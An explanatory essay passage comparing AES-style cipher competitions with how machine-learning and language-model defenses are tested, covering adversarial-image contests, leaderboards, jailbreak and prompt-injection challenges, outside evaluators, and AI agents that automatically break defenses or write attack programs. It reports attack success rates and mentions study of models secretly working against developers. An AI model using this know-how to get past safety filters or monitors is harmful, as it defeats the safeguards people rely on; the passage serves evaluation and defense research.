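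To win, a defense first had to be "staked": a review board or the defense's designers had to put up a small prize for breaking it. The first staked defense to go 90 days unbroken would receive half of the prize pool, and attackers would receive the other half. The organizers had not yet fixed the size of the pool. Before paying a defender, the board would recheck every picture the judges had rejected, in case one was a valid attack.

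The plan also made the contest continuous. The organizers would publish all attack pictures at the end of each week, and a new defense had to withstand all previously published pictures before it could enter. That rule would have stopped designers from resubmitting a defense already known to fail. But a designer could satisfy it by patching the specific failures, much like the amateurs Schneier complained about, and only another 90 days of attacks would show whether the defense had improved beyond those patches.

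Before launching the contest, the organizers opened a warm-up to get proof that someone could beat three fixed attacks. They did not think this would prove much, because they had written a worthless defense that completely stopped two of the three by adding random noise to the picture and hiding the model's confidence.

The warm-up took more than a year. The contest's page, *unrestricted adversarial examples*, lists a December 2019 entry by Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato that scored 100% against every attack. In April 2020, according to the dated copy in Ecosyste.ms' *Awesome*, the organizers wrote that they were verifying the entry and preparing to launch the full contest. They appear never to have launched it. The code was last changed in September 2020, according to Good First Issue's *unrestricted adversarial examples*, a listing from December 2025. Ecosyste.ms' *Issues* shows that one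 user eventually asked whether the contest had been abandoned.

So nobody knows whether any defense would have lasted 90 days. In the same list of questions, users kept asking which pictures counted as unambiguous and what "occluded" meant, which suggests that judging entries was difficult in practice. A computer can check a forged signature in a fraction of a second, but this contest needed a definition of a bird, a panel of people and an appeals process.

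### RobustBench

A leaderboard avoids these drawbacks by running the same automatic attacks on every defense, with no closing date. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced the best-known one, which has evaluated more than 120 image classifiers. Its standard test, AutoAttack, combines several attacks and needs no adjustment for each model. In an earlier large study, AutoAttack gave lower robustness figures than designers had published in almost all cases.

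Automatic attacks are reliable only on defenses that do not interfere with them. Ecosyste.ms' *robustbench*, a copy of the project's documentation, explains that RobustBench therefore accepts only models that provide usable gradients, involve no randomness and do not run an optimization while classifying. Most of the designs that were broken in the 2018 re-test would be ineligible. These rules make the ranking more trustworthy, but the designer of an excluded defense learns nothing from it about whether the defense works.

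The organizers also accept results from people who attack a particular model by hand, and they list the lowest accuracy any attack has produced beside AutoAttack's figure. MeanSparse shows why both numbers are needed. Its designers took the best existing models and added a step that suppresses small variations inside the network. The table uses RobustBench figures for changes of at most 8 levels per pixel and includes the corresponding entries for CIFAR-100, a collection with a hundred kinds of object.

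| Model | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Lowest accuracy found |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: original model | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10: with MeanSparse | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-100: original model | 42.67% | 42.66% |
| CIFAR-100: with MeanSparse | 44.78% | 42.25% |

When tested with AutoAttack alone, MeanSparse improved both models and took first place. Two of AutoAttack's own methods were then rerun with a smooth approximation in place of the added step, the technique that had defeated thermometer encoding. In that test, the altered models did slightly worse than the originals. The AutoAttack scores were off by only two or three percentage points, far less than in the re-tests, so the entry rules do seem to keep out the worst cases, though an error of two points is enough to change which model ranks first.

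A good score is also weak evidence of how a classifier handles other kinds of damage to a picture. In an example from the project's documentation, an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier labels 74.4% of pictures correctly in heavy artificial fog, while three classifiers trained to resist adversarial examples label between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. According to the documentation, such training does help on average over many kinds of corruption.

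The leaderboard nonetheless shows real progress. On CIFAR-10, the best accuracy rose from 59.53% for a model published in 2019 to 73.71% for one from 2024, compared with 47% for Mądry's model in the 2018 re-test. *VanillaBench* (July 2026) still calls RobustBench the most widely used standard benchmark of its kind, though it criticizes the lack of undefended models for comparison. However, the leading CIFAR-10 model dates from 2024, as do the newest entries in the RobustBench table for CIFAR-100, where the leader still fails on more than half of the attacked pictures. Researchers may have run out of ideas or turned to language models.

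The robust-ml site, which Athalye and colleagues recommended in 2018, works more like the literature on ciphers. It lists each published defense with its designers' exact claim, its threat model and any analyses by outsiders. It includes designs that RobustBench excludes, but each analysis takes an expert's time.

Building a version of RobustBench for language models would be difficult because people disagree about what counts as a successful attack. Schwinn and colleagues point out that one benchmark treats reproducing copyrighted text as a security failure, although some developers never tried to prevent it. A single overall score then mixes a model's robustness with its developer's policy. Most testers also use another language model to judge the answers, and studies have found that such judges are often only slightly better than guessing.

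### Contests on language models

People have run contests despite these problems, and the contests are easy to enter when an attack is just text. In a 2024 contest at SaTML, a conference on secure machine learning, teams wrote defenses to stop a language model from revealing a secret string, and then teams attacked each other's defenses. The AES competition worked similarly on a larger scale, with entrants attacking each other's ciphers. The SaTML organizers reported that attackers got past every defense at least once, and they published more than 137,000 conversations from the contest.

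In LLMail-Inject, a challenge that Microsoft helped organize, participants sent emails to a simulated assistant to try to make it take actions its user had not requested. The organizers protected the assistant with several known defenses, and 839 participants made 208,095 different attempts. Because the organizers chose the defenses, no designer was defending their own work against rivals.

The company Gray Swan and the UK government's AI Security Institute organized a much larger contest in 2025. Participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI agents to violate policies they were supposed to follow, and more than 60,000 of the attempts succeeded, or about 3.3%. Even at that low rate, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. The organizers found that nearly all the agents violated most of the policies within 10 to 100 attempts.

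Anthropic's tests of its classifiers, which filter a language model's inputs and outputs, are the closest example of a defender revising a system and attackers trying again. The company first offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get the model to answer ten forbidden questions. According to Anthropic, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours on this over two months, and nobody succeeded. That version refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so Anthropic revised it and opened the new version to the public for a week in February 2025. Of the 339 people who took part, four got through all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000.

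The second result shows that two months of failed attacks on one version of a system are weak evidence about the next. NIST rejected the revised CRYPTON for a similar reason, and developers of language models change their systems far more often than NIST let designers change a cipher. The second result does not prove that the first test was careless, since the system had changed between the tests and the questions were different.

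### What does it mean to survive?

The image contests differ from AES on nearly every point that made failed attacks informative.

| Contest | What attackers had | Time for attacks | Whom they attacked | Reward | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES | Full design | About two years | Any rival | Federal standard | No attack cheaper than claimed, then speed and cost |
| NIPS 2017 | Nothing about the entries | Three months | All rivals at once | Place in a ranking | Highest average accuracy |
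| MNIST challenge | Design, later also weights | Nearly five years | One fixed network | Place in a ranking | None |
| Vision challenge, 2018 | 1,000 queries per picture | Four months | The five best rivals | Computing credits | Largest change needed to fool the model |
| Bird or bicycle (planned) | Code and weights | 90 days per defense | Any staked defense | Cash | Not one confident error |

The planned bird-or-bicycle contest matches AES best, but what a win there would have meant depends on how many defenses are bad to begin with. By the earlier formula, a surviving cipher had about a 5% chance of hiding a flaw when a third of the candidates were weak and attackers found 90% of the flaws. If 80% of machine learning defenses are breakable, which the re-tests make plausible, a defense that survived attackers who found 90% of the flaws would have a 29% chance of being breakable. If 90 days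 were long enough to find only half of the flaws, the chance would be 67%. These rates are invented, but a field with a worse record clearly needs a longer or harder test to reach the same confidence.

A bad defense can also win by luck when organizers reward the first defense to survive. If 20 bad defenses each have a 5% chance of lasting 90 days because nobody happens to try the right attack, the chance that at least one wins the prize is 64%. The AES competition limited this risk by accepting entries only once and concentrating later attacks on a few finalists.

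A shorter contest can still support a modest claim. If hundreds of people with a cash incentive fail to break a defense in a week, a casual attacker who tries for an afternoon will probably fail too. Some defenses aim only to stop casual attackers. Contest participants broke Anthropic's classifiers, which would have eliminated a cipher from its competition. Anthropic still deployed them with Claude Opus 4 three months later, in May 2025, because a filter that makes most attacks slow and difficult is useful even if the best attackers get through.

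That is also one of the few cases of a defense going from a public contest into wide use. NIST had promised to standardize the AES winner, but the organizers of the image contests offered only rankings, credits or cash. The winners of those contests and the leading models on RobustBench have mostly served other researchers, who can download dozens of them and try to build more robust ones.

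## Can hired evaluators and automated attackers supply the missing scrutiny?

Most of the defenses people rely on every day have never entered a public contest. They run inside commercial products whose makers often keep the models and filters secret. Cryptanalysts can attack a cipher at home because Kerckhoffs's principle lets its designers publish everything except the key. But an outsider who wants to attack a commercial language model's defenses has to use the company's servers, which requires the company's permission.

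### Permission to attack

Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reports that leading companies' terms of service prohibit outside safety research, including jailbreaking ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini to look for threats to national security. Researchers who do it anyway risk losing their accounts or being sued. Yet in July 2023 the largest AI companies signed a pledge at the White House to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. Almost a year later, few of them had kept it, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

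In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a "safe harbor". *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) describes two promises that companies could make. The legal promise is not to sue people who test a company's systems in good faith and follow the usual practice for disclosing security flaws, which is to tell the company first and give it time to fix them. The technical promise is not to close those people's accounts. The paper's most important condition is that the company must not be the only judge of good faith, as Meta and Anthropic could be under their policies at the time. Otherwise it could wait for an embarrassing result and then decide the tester had acted in bad faith.

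American law only partly protects testers. In 2022 the Justice Department said it would stop prosecuting good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. But the policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research, as Ilona Cohen of the bug bounty platform HackerOne explained in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. Researchers also asked the US Copyright Office for an exemption from the ban on circumventing digital locks. The office refused, partly because it thought the ban did not apply to several common testing techniques. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* warns that other techniques may still be illegal.

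HackerOne has since written its own safe harbor for AI research. A company that adopts it promises to take no legal action against good-faith testers and to support them if someone else does. It covers only the systems of companies that adopt it. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control. OpenAI selects outside testers from applicants and commissions their work, and some of them work only five or ten hours a year. Anthropic supports testers' right to publish but asks to coordinate the timing, and it allows them to do only what is needed to prove a flaw exists.

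That last rule makes sense for ordinary software, where one successful intrusion proves that a vulnerability exists. It suits machine learning defenses less well, because one successful jailbreak shows that a filter can fail, but measuring how often it fails takes hundreds of attempts. Anthropic's and OpenAI's bounty programs for jailbreaks invite repeated attacks, but participants must sign non-disclosure agreements, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers.

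### Testers with privileged access

Companies give some outside groups more access than they give customers. The index lists several groups that tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release, including government institutes in the United States and Britain. It draws on public documents and the companies' own survey answers.

Many such tests remove the defenses. OpenAI gave some evaluators a version of its model without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, and Google DeepMind switched off its filters. The evaluators could then measure how much the model might help a criminal if its defenses failed, but not how hard those defenses were to break.

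The UK AI Security Institute has also examined defenses. OpenAI gave it prototype safeguards, the design of the system that monitors conversations, the unpublished policy on biological content and the reasoning of the monitoring models. A tester with this information knows nearly as much as the attacker Kerckhoffs had in mind, who knows the whole method.

The Future of Life Institute lists no financial ties between OpenAI and the British institute, which is a government body. OpenAI gives evaluators who need it free use of its models. It has also committed $7.5 million to a research fund that the institute created, although that money is for independent researchers. Evaluators need OpenAI's approval to publish results from pre-release tests, and OpenAI has the final say on what appears in its own reports. Some findings stay private because the governments prefer it.

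Outside evaluators also get little time. Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind gave any outside group more than three weeks of continuous access before the latest releases that the index covers. By Carlini's figures, an expert needs nearly that long to test one image defense properly.

Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in the summer of 2025, hoping to find problems that their own tests had missed. Unlike the AES entrants, neither company could eliminate its rival from a competition, and the models they tested were already public.

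### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, after AI agents had broken into other organizations' systems, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same.

Anthropic first chose the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays for the work directly, and Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

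The right to publish was harder to settle. Amodei had written that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that, as late as October 5, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators published because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it already knew would control their own methods and conclusions, but it reserved the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information.

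Anthropic soon agreed to fairly generous terms with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company announced on October 15 that six METR employees had begun working inside it. They can see nearly everything that Anthropic's own risk evaluators see, with exceptions such as customer data and model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their reports and can redact material only in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly if it thinks the redactions go too far.

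OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. The blogger thezvi quotes Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. A team of six from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Evaluators get the internal resources that OpenAI thinks each assessment needs. thezvi praises the choice of evaluators but argues that they are getting less access than Altman had promised.

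Embedded evaluators also depend on employees feeling free to talk to them. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees that autumn, and that two of them said they were fired over how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says that the three had broken its rules on sensitive information.

So far, these evaluators are mostly studying problems other than jailbreaks. Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's training encouraged its models to work secretly against their developers, and whether the company's monitoring would catch a model that did. That monitoring is a safeguard against the model itself, rather than against a user or a malicious web page. METR's access at Anthropic includes the company's safeguards, so METR's staff could examine the jailbreak filters.

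### What an auditor would check

Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, starting in 2028. The developer pays, but the payment may not depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor receives unredacted documents and reports whether the developer has substantially complied with its legal duties regarding its published framework for managing severe risks. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

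An auditor could therefore find that a company had followed every procedure in its framework even though anyone could still get past its filters. The audit could still reveal that a company had skipped tests it claimed to have run. As of mid-2026, the Future of Life Institute had found no mention by any of the nine developers of independent experts checking the company's own safety evaluations.

At the end of September, six companies also pledged at the White House to work with an outside auditor or evaluator on their safety practices. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes these steps as voluntary.

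| Scrutiny | Who pays | Who chooses the tests | What the public sees | What it examines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute at OpenAI | UK government | Presumably the institute, within the access it gets | Findings that OpenAI has reviewed; some stay private | Safeguards, and the model without them |
| METR at Anthropic | METR, if Anthropic's stated plan for nonprofits applies | METR | METR's reports, minus a few categories | Risks, incidents and practices |
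| Apollo at OpenAI | OpenAI offers to pay all its evaluators | Apollo, on four claims set out in advance | Two reports, minus confidential evidence | Training and monitoring |
| Auditor under SB 315 | The developer | The law sets the question | A summary and a redacted report | Compliance with procedures |
| Open cryptanalysis | Mostly the attackers' employers | The attackers | The full attack | The cipher |

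A reader can repeat the whole test only in the case described in the last row. A cryptographer who doubted the attack on SIKE could run the program. But an evaluator's report on a commercial model may rest on evidence that readers can't see, and they cannot try an attack on the same version once the company has replaced it. Confidentiality also makes it harder for testers to build on each other's partial successes, as cryptanalysts did when they extended attacks on AES round by round.

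The same few groups also work for several companies. Apollo tested models for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, so a type of attack its staff overlook could go untested at all three. The companies choose their evaluators, so a company that dislikes a critical report can hire someone else next time.

Unlike cryptanalysts, privileged evaluators can inspect training data, internal logs and past incidents, which may reveal problems that no amount of outside attack would expose. A cipher has no comparable history. But the evaluators' conclusions may not hold under other conditions. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that test results reveal much beyond the specific settings in which testers ran the model.

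### Programs that attack image defenses

Hired evaluators are as scarce as cryptanalysts, and a program that attacked defenses automatically could relieve the shortage. It would be especially useful for breaking individual defenses, because researchers rarely consider a single break worth publishing. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) sets language models this task.

They started with 612,495 papers from ten years and used software to pick out 1,652 that might describe defenses against adversarial examples. They narrowed these by hand to 211 varied defenses with public code. Most of the code would not run even after a few hours of work, usually because it relied on outdated software or lacked instructions. The final benchmark has 51 implementations from 46 papers, plus 24 simplified versions of published defenses from a course that teaches people how to break them.

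An AI agent that can write and run programs receives the defense's code and 1,000 images. It has to alter the images within a fixed limit so that the defended classifier mislabels them. The attack succeeds if the classifier's accuracy falls below half of what it was on the original images, which a computer can check without a human judge.

The table combines results from the March 2025 version with later ones from the conference version, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*.

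| Attacker | Simplified defenses broken | Real defenses broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest group of agents | 87% | 37% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4 did almost equally well on the simplified code, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real defenses. A test on the simplified code alone would have largely missed this difference, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet could attack clean code but rarely succeeded on messy, real research software.

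Claude 3.7 Sonnet first had to make each defense process an image in a standard form. It managed this for 31 of the 51 implementations, so it never tested the security of the other 20. It obtained usable gradients for 22 implementations, carried out a simple one-step attack on 13 and completed a stronger attack on 11. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written for the first version of TensorFlow, a machine learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that this version lacks. Judged by this test alone, those defenses would look robust because their code was old.

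Carlini's *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses* contains logs of the agents' attempts, including the failures. Readers can use them to check whether an agent tried a sensible attack or spent its time on software errors. This is an advantage of automation, since human attackers seldom write up their failures.

The agents' failure to break a defense is still weak evidence that it works. The human re-tests make it plausible that 80% of the 51 defenses, or about 41, are breakable. The strongest group of agents broke about 19. If the 80% rate is right, about 22 of the 32 defenses that survived, or 69%, are also breakable. The agents' successes need checking too. According to the March paper, a break on the benchmark may not count against the original defense, because the benchmark sometimes uses a simplified version or poor settings.

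No published results appear to cover models from 2026, which would probably do better. The newer evidence about automated attackers comes mostly from language model defenses.

### Programs that attack language models

In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents wrote new attack programs instead of attacking directly. The agents started with 33 existing programs that search for a short string of text to add to a prompt. They repeatedly modified the programs, ran the new versions with a fixed amount of compute, and kept what worked.

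One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard, an OpenAI model for screening other models' inputs and outputs. On 40 harmful requests that the agents had not seen during development, the best older program got past it 48% of the time and the best new one 80%. Panfilov, Romov and colleagues had reported 40% for the new programs and at most 10% for the old ones in a conference abstract for *Claudini*. The roughly fivefold difference between the two figures for the older programs shows that such rates depend heavily on how the testers run the attacks.

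The second target was MetaSecAlign, one of the 12 language model defenses that Nasr and colleagues had broken in 2025. The agents developed their attack programs on unrelated models, which they tried to make produce random strings. The best program then made MetaSecAlign print an attacker's chosen word in all 50 tests, while the best older program succeeded 82% of the time after careful tuning. A real attacker would want to do more than print one word, but the result shows that agents can improve an attack without seeing the defense.

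Most of the progress came from combining parts of older attacks and adjusting their settings. *Claudini* reports that new ideas were rare and that the agents did much worse when they started with only one older program. The two best agents, built on models from different companies, also arrived at the same idea. Running many such agents may therefore add less independent scrutiny than their number suggests.

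The programs also need the model's weights to compute gradients. Automated attacks take less work, but outsiders can run them only on models whose weights they can get. Most commercial models are therefore off limits unless the company grants access.

Other automated attackers have been much less successful. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested a program that generates prompt injections for a particular defense. The table shows attack success rates for two models, first with the benchmark's fixed attacks and then with AutoDojo's.

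| Defense | GPT-4o mini: fixed | GPT-4o mini: AutoDojo | Gemini 2.5 Flash: fixed | Gemini 2.5 Flash: AutoDojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 6.6% | 14.8% | 6.8% | 13.4% |
| Protect AI | 8.2% | 19.1% | 6.4% | 8.6% |
| DataFilter | 21.4% | 36.6% | 26.4% | 32.3% |
| DRIFT | 3.6% | 7.7% | 2.9% | 5.9% |

AutoDojo had little effect on two other defenses, Progent and ROPE, but that is little evidence of how strong they are. AutoDojo also succeeded in fewer than one in five attempts against PIGuard and Protect AI, two filters known to be weak. Nasr and colleagues had used a search program to get past PIGuard 49% to 71% of the time and Protect AI 81% to 90% of the time. The comparison is imperfect because the experiments used different models and tasks, and on AutoDojo's benchmark both filters stopped the agents from doing most of their ordinary work, which may have blocked some attacks too.

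*AgentDyn* (2026) illustrates the same danger with handwritten attacks. Attacks adapted to each scenario succeeded only 2.1% of the time against GPT-5 mini, 5.6% against GPT-5.1 and 3.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the paper concludes that attacks now lag behind defenses. However, Nasr and colleagues' search program had beaten an undefended GPT-5 mini 75% of the time on a different benchmark, so the low rates may mostly reflect weak handwritten attacks.

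Designers have to decide what to do when an automated attacker achieves little. *APEX* (2026) presents a defense for AI agents and reports that no adaptive attack succeeded against it on two benchmarks. The paper also tried AutoDojo on a third benchmark, found that it barely improved on the original attacks, and left it out of the adaptive tests. It was right not to present a weak attack as a hard test, and it acknowledged that a broader evaluation would need stronger attacks. But readers still don't know what a strong attacker could do on that third benchmark.

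Some models have become harder to attack. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a comparison in which attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Schneier thinks that preventing prompt injection in general is impossible, but that developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases. But the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 3.1% with one attempt to 20.0% with 15, and an automated attacker can make thousands of attempts unless the company notices and blocks it.

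### When does an automated failure count?

The attacks that Anthropic's model found on HAWK and AES are convincing because people could check them. An AI system's failure to find an attack is harder to interpret. If the researchers had let the model give up on AES when it first tried to, they would have recorded a failure even though a better attack existed.

Checking an attack can also take longer than finding it, as it did with the AES attack. Attacks on machine learning defenses are easier to check automatically, at least for image classifiers, because anyone can run the altered images through the defense and count the errors. Jailbreaks are harder to check, since someone has to judge whether an answer is harmful.

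Before treating an automated attacker's failure as evidence that a defense is secure, testers should measure how often the attacker breaks defenses already known to be breakable. Even if it breaks 20 out of 20, its true success rate on such defenses could be as low as 86%, because a tool with that rate would get a perfect score about 5% of the time. If 80% of new defenses are breakable and the tool misses 14% of those, a defense that survives it still has about a 36% chance of being breakable. That is much lower than the 69% for the AutoAdvExBench agents, but still too high by the standards of cryptography.

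The 20 test defenses would also have to be new to the tool. A language model may have been trained on the paper that broke a well-known defense, in which case its success shows memory rather than skill. The AutoAdvExBench team did not worry much about this in March 2025, because their agents did badly even when given the attack paper. The concern is more serious for stronger models. Testers could avoid it by building new defenses with deliberate flaws, although the tool might still miss a kind of flaw that the testers had not thought of.

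Designers can also misuse a public attack tool by adjusting their defense until the tool fails. Even without such tuning, a score against standard attacks can mislead, as MeanSparse's did on RobustBench. A conference could make tuning harder by running its own attacker on each defense after the submission deadline. The AutoAdvExBench agents cost at most $3.74 per defense in model fees, so testing 100 submissions would cost less than $400. More thorough searches would cost far more, since the attack on HAWK took about $100,000 of computing. Designers would also have to submit code that runs, which AutoAdvExBench obtained for only 46 of its 211 papers.

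## What did cipher competitions have that machine learning lacks?

More evaluators and better attack programs will make machine learning defenses as trustworthy as AES only if machine learning and cryptography are alike in other ways. Carlini compared the two fields in a talk at the USENIX Security conference on August 15, 2019. One of his last slides reads "The Year is 1997", the year NIST called for AES candidates, and on another he asks whether machine learning is where cryptography was in the 1990s. If it is, the field may need only a good competition and a few years. Carlini answered "maybe not", gave two reasons, and placed machine learning about half a century further back, at "crypto pre-Shannon".

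### A defense starts at one in two

His first reason concerns how likely an attack is to succeed. He credited the comparison to David Evans, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, who had presented a version of it the year before in *Is "adversarial examples" an Adversarial Example?* (Evans, 2018). The table combines Carlini's numbers with Evans's notes on how each field describes attackers and whether it expects proofs.

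| Field | Chance of a successful attack | Counts as broken at | How the field describes attackers | Proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 2^-128 | 2^-127 | By their information and computing power | Required |
| Computer systems | 2^-32 | 2^-20 | By their capabilities, motives and rationality | Common |
| Machine learning | 2^-1 | 2^0 | By their access to the model | "making progress?" |

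The chance of guessing a 128-bit key on the first try is 2^-128, and cryptographers call a cipher broken if an attack doubles that chance. An attack on a machine learning defense starts with roughly a one-in-two chance of success, and the defense counts as broken when the attack always works. For example, in 2018 attackers could fool Mądry's adversarially trained model on 53% of CIFAR-10 pictures. For the best RobustBench model from 2024, the figure is about 26%, so in six years the exponent went from about -1 to about -2.

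The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the cipher figure is for a single guess and the classifier figure is for an attacker who has tried hard. But an attacker who makes 2^60 guesses at a 128-bit key still has only a 2^-68 chance of finding it.

Cipher users also get early warning of attacks. In an interview on *The Adversarial Mind*, an early 2025 episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast, Carlini said that cryptographers worry about an attack that takes 2^127 operations because attacks only get better. He estimated that a determined person can carry out 2^60 operations at home and a nation perhaps 2^80. The attack would therefore have to become about 140 trillion times faster before even a nation could use it. A machine learning defense that already fails half the time gives its users no such warning before real harm.

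A cipher's designer can also increase security easily, since each extra key bit doubles the work of brute force. Designers of machine learning defenses have no equivalent. Some defenses do slow attacks down, but Nasr and colleagues deny that an attack is cryptographically hard because it needs a cluster of graphics processors for 24 hours.

Classifiers also make mistakes when nobody is attacking them. An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier mislabels about 5% of unaltered pictures, or 2^-4.3, so no protection against attackers could bring its total failure rate near 2^-20. Carlini (2021), in *Adversarially (non-)Robust Machine Learning*, gave such errors as a third reason to doubt the comparison with the 1990s. Models also do worse on pictures that differ from their training data for reasons unrelated to an attack.

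### What Shannon supplied

Claude Shannon was an American mathematician who worked on secret communication at Bell Telephone Laboratories during the Second World War. In 1949 he published a mathematical theory of ciphers. Kerckhoffs and other early writers could say whether codebreakers had defeated a cipher, but they had no exact definition of security. Shannon gave one. A cipher has perfect secrecy if, for every message M and ciphertext C,

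P(M | C) = P(M)

Perfect secrecy means that someone who sees the ciphertext knows no more about the message than before. Shannon used this definition to prove that the one-time pad needs a key as long as the message.

Shannon also worked out how much ciphertext an attacker needs before only one key gives a sensible message. A cipher that swaps each letter for another has 26! possible keys, or about 2^88. English is so predictable that each intercepted letter removes about 3.2 bits of uncertainty about the key, so roughly 28 letters (88/3.2) are enough in principle. Shannon treated the work needed to find that key, which may still be large, as a separate question. For practical ciphers he recommended confusion, which makes the relationship between key and ciphertext complicated, and diffusion, which spreads the influence of each part of the message across the ciphertext. AES gets confusion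 mainly from its S-box and diffusion from shifting rows and mixing columns.

Carlini presented his second reason almost entirely in pictures. His slides show altered images labeled with L2 distances of 100 and 75, an original for comparison, and then the claim about Shannon. The L2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values in a picture, and researchers claim that many defenses withstand any change below some limit on it. Carlini doesn't state his point in the slides, but it is probably that this distance is a poor guide to what a person sees.

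For example, suppose a color picture is 224 pixels wide and 224 high, with values from 0 to 1. Adding 0.19 to every value brightens the picture and changes it by a distance of about 74. Turning a block of 43 by 43 pixels from black to white changes it by about the same distance. People would still recognize a dog in the brighter picture, but the white block might cover its head.

Evans (2019) also linked the claim to definitions in *FOSAD Trustworthy Machine Learning*, which he taught at a summer school 12 days after Carlini's talk. He asked whether machine learning could describe attackers as precisely as cryptography does and prove strong security against them. He called the current state "Pre-Shannon" and credited Carlini.

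Yet AES has no general proof of security, as Carlini told Cognitive Revolution. People trust it mainly because attacks on it have failed. Evans's word "required" therefore fits other parts of cryptography better than AES. Carlini thought machine learning might also reach a strong defense by fixing the flaws each attack exposed, without anyone understanding why the result worked. He was skeptical, and said he would prefer a defense with a reason behind it. Cryptographers in 1997 could do without such a reason partly because they agreed on what would prove a cipher weak.

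In 2022 Carlini contrasted the two fields more sharply in *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*. He said AES had become "basically perfect" in less than six years, while after more than six years machine learning researchers were still publishing defenses that undergraduates could break. The comparison is a little unfair, because AES entrants had two decades of public work on DES to learn from. His slides date the discovery of adversarial examples in neural networks to 2013, so even in 2026 the field is younger than public cryptanalysis was when NIST chose Rijndael. But Carlini also showed how far image generators had come between 2014 and 2022, so the field's youth alone does not explain the slow progress on defenses.

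### An exact statement of what counts as an attack

Cryptographers can define an attacker's success without asking what any message means. Evans gives the example of semantic security, which Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali developed in the 1980s. It requires that an attacker who has intercepted a ciphertext gain no advantage over one who has not. An equivalent test is a game in which the attacker picks two messages of equal length, the defender encrypts one of them at random, and the attacker guesses which. The attacker's advantage is

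|P(correct guess) − 1/2|

The scheme fails if any attacker with feasible computing power has more than a negligible advantage.

Testing a classifier differs from testing a cipher because somebody has to know the right answer. Evans compares two definitions of an adversarial example. Under the first, it is any input close to the original that the model labels differently. Every classifier that gives more than one answer then has adversarial examples, because two almost identical pictures can lie on either side of the line between "dog" and "truck". Under the second, it is any input close to the original that the model labels wrongly. A perfect classifier then has none, but a tester needs the true label of every possible picture, and Evans points out that anyone who could compute those labels would not need the classifier.

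Designers usually avoid the problem by assuming that a small enough change never alters the true label. Evans objects that limiting the size of the change restricts attackers unnaturally, and that this approach treats all mistakes as equally serious.

Some machine learning problems have a clear test for success. Evans's group attacked programs that detect malicious PDF files. It altered the files at random, kept the versions that the detector rated less suspicious, and opened them in a vulnerable copy of Adobe Reader on a simulated network. An attack succeeded if the file was still harmful and the detector classified it as benign, however much the file had changed. A single insertion was enough to make the attack succeed for 162 of the 500 malicious files. The lack of an exact test is therefore a problem mainly for tasks that depend on human judgment.

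It can be unclear whether an attack on a language model has succeeded. People disagree over what is harmful, and Schwinn and colleagues note that many answers fall between a refusal and real help. A model might agree to explain how to make a weapon and then give instructions that don't work. Two testers could count this answer differently without either making a mistake.

### A fixed target that many people use

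Any two correct programs for AES-128 produce the same ciphertext from the same plaintext and key, so an attack on one applies to the other. Results for language models are harder to transfer between laboratories. According to Schwinn and colleagues, tests can be hard to compare even with the same model, data and attack, because software libraries differ in how they split up text, format a conversation or round the model's internal numbers.

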